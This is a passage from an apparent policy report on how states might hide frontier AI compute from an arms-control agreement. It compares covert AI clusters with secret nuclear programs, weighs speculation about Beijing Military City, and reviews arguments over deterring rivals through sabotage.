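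These cases suggest that a hidden project is most likely to be discovered during construction. Outsiders learned of Natanz, Fordow and Al Kibar before they were operating. But the sample is biased because it leaves out plants that nobody has found. As late as July 2008, Wood and colleagues wrote that no evidence of a North Korean enrichment plant had emerged, yet the suspected plant at Kangson was probably several years old by then.

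The cases also count against the idea that penalties deter small states. Iran, Syria and North Korea all went ahead, though they were much poorer than the great powers. Their leaders probably saw nuclear weapons as protection against being overthrown, and a government that saw advanced AI the same way might accept similar risks.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A centrifuge plant is much cheaper and easier to hide than a large AI cluster. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* quotes the scientist R. Scott Kemp, who estimated in 2014 that a plant able to enrich uranium for one bomb a year might cost as little as $20 million. It would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. A thousand H100s would cost about as much and draw about as much power, but a 100 MW site would cost 150 times as much as Kemp's plant.

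Wood and colleagues put the power use of a typical centrifuge plant at 160 watts per square meter, about the same as a restaurant or cafeteria, which makes it impossible to detect with infrared images. The older gaseous diffusion plants used 10,000 watts per square meter. A 10 MW AI cluster in a 2,000-square-meter building uses 5,000 watts per square meter, so its heat is much closer to that of a diffusion plant. During the Second World War, the American diffusion plant at Oak Ridge covered 44 acres and employed about 12,000 people. A frontier data center is a project on that scale, and there is no AI equivalent of the centrifuge that would do the same work with a small fraction of the electricity.

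Tracking chips from the factory should work better against small states than controls on centrifuges did. The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan sold centrifuge parts and blueprints to Iran and Libya, and Iran went on to install thousands of machines. Advanced AI chips come from a few factories that depend on very specialized suppliers. China can make its own chips, though less efficient ones, but a small state could not make them from purchased blueprints.

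Other differences favor the cheater. Bombing the Al Kibar reactor before it started up kept Syria from getting any plutonium from it, but bombing a cluster after it had trained a model would not eliminate the model if the state had already copied it elsewhere. A trained model is a file, and the state could run it on far fewer chips than it needed for training.

### Beijing Military City

In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, suggests that a military complex under construction southwest of Beijing might shelter a huge data center for a covert AI program. The complex covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon. Webster argues that its official purpose explains the heavy security, that it has room to expand, and that a nearby lake could provide cooling and partly mask the heat.

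The facts come from a *Financial Times* investigation. Straight Arrow News' *China building military base 10x larger than the Pentagon* reports that about 100 cranes were working on underground facilities connected by tunnels, and that the authorities had closed popular hiking trails nearby. AsiaNews (2025) reports that large-scale construction began in mid-2024 and that military experts think the deep holes are for bunkers to protect China's military leaders in a war.

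Webster acknowledges there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there. What outsiders have seen fits a command bunker just as well, so it is very weak evidence for a data center. The argument about the lake is also doubtful for a frontier-scale site. A gigawatt of heat would warm one square kilometer of still water by 25 to 50 degrees, according to the earlier rough estimate of how lakes lose heat, and this would reveal the site instead of masking it.

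Foreign governments and newspapers already watch the complex closely, so it would also be a strange place to hide something. But as with Pickaxe Mountain, they know where it is without knowing everything inside. An agreement that exempted military bases from inspection would leave China and every other party with places like this.

### The threat of sabotage

States might also deter one another without an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that any great power would sabotage a rival's project to stop the rival from gaining control of the world through superintelligence. It would try covert interference or cyberattacks first, then missiles if those failed. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If each side expects such attacks, neither has much reason to race.

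A state could try to escape the threat of sabotage by hiding or burying its compute, since attackers have to know where it is. Hendrycks and colleagues expect underground data centers to take three to five times as long to build as open ones, compared with about twice as long in the middle-case timetable. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers critics by arguing that frontier data centers are too large and hot to bury easily, and that protecting them would make a developer much less competitive. On this view, the concealment penalty strengthens the threat of sabotage, because a state can avoid the risk of attack only by hiding its compute and falling behind.

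Arnold mainly objects that rivals cannot observe each other well enough. A government might mistake an ordinary cloud computing project for a bid for dominance and attack without cause, or it might watch only chips and buildings and miss a breakthrough in methods. The Modern War Institute's *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw* also expresses doubt that great powers would recognize the critical threshold before a rival crossed it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without a policy of sabotage.

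MIRI doubts that attacks would stop a determined state, noting in its essay that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. A developer could restore a sabotaged training run from a saved copy, and spreading hardware over many sites would limit what any one attack destroyed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favors deterrence but also expects it to slow AI progress rather than halt it permanently.

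Delaney estimates about a 25% chance that Chinese sabotage would make the United States back down if it were leading in AI. He multiplies three probabilities: a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it would then carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Delaney says the United States might not back down, partly because it could use hardened underground data centers and distributed training, but adds that building them would take time and could let China catch up.

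Some researchers at RAND, an American research organization, prefer other approaches. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to focus on surviving whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

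These objections apply less to a covert program under an agreement than to an open race. A leading developer with many sites could lose one and carry on, but a covert program might have only one large site, and replacing it would take almost three years in the middle case. Finding the cluster would still be the main difficulty, but the evidence needed to justify an attack would be simpler, because any large undeclared cluster would break the rules, whatever it was computing.

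The threat of attack is much more credible against some states than others. Israel and the United States have bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which had nuclear weapons, but not in North Korea, which has them. An attack on a hidden site in China or the United States could start a nuclear war, so the other country would be more likely to impose sanctions or leave the agreement and resume its own training. A return to open competition would hurt China more than the United States, because China has far fewer chips.
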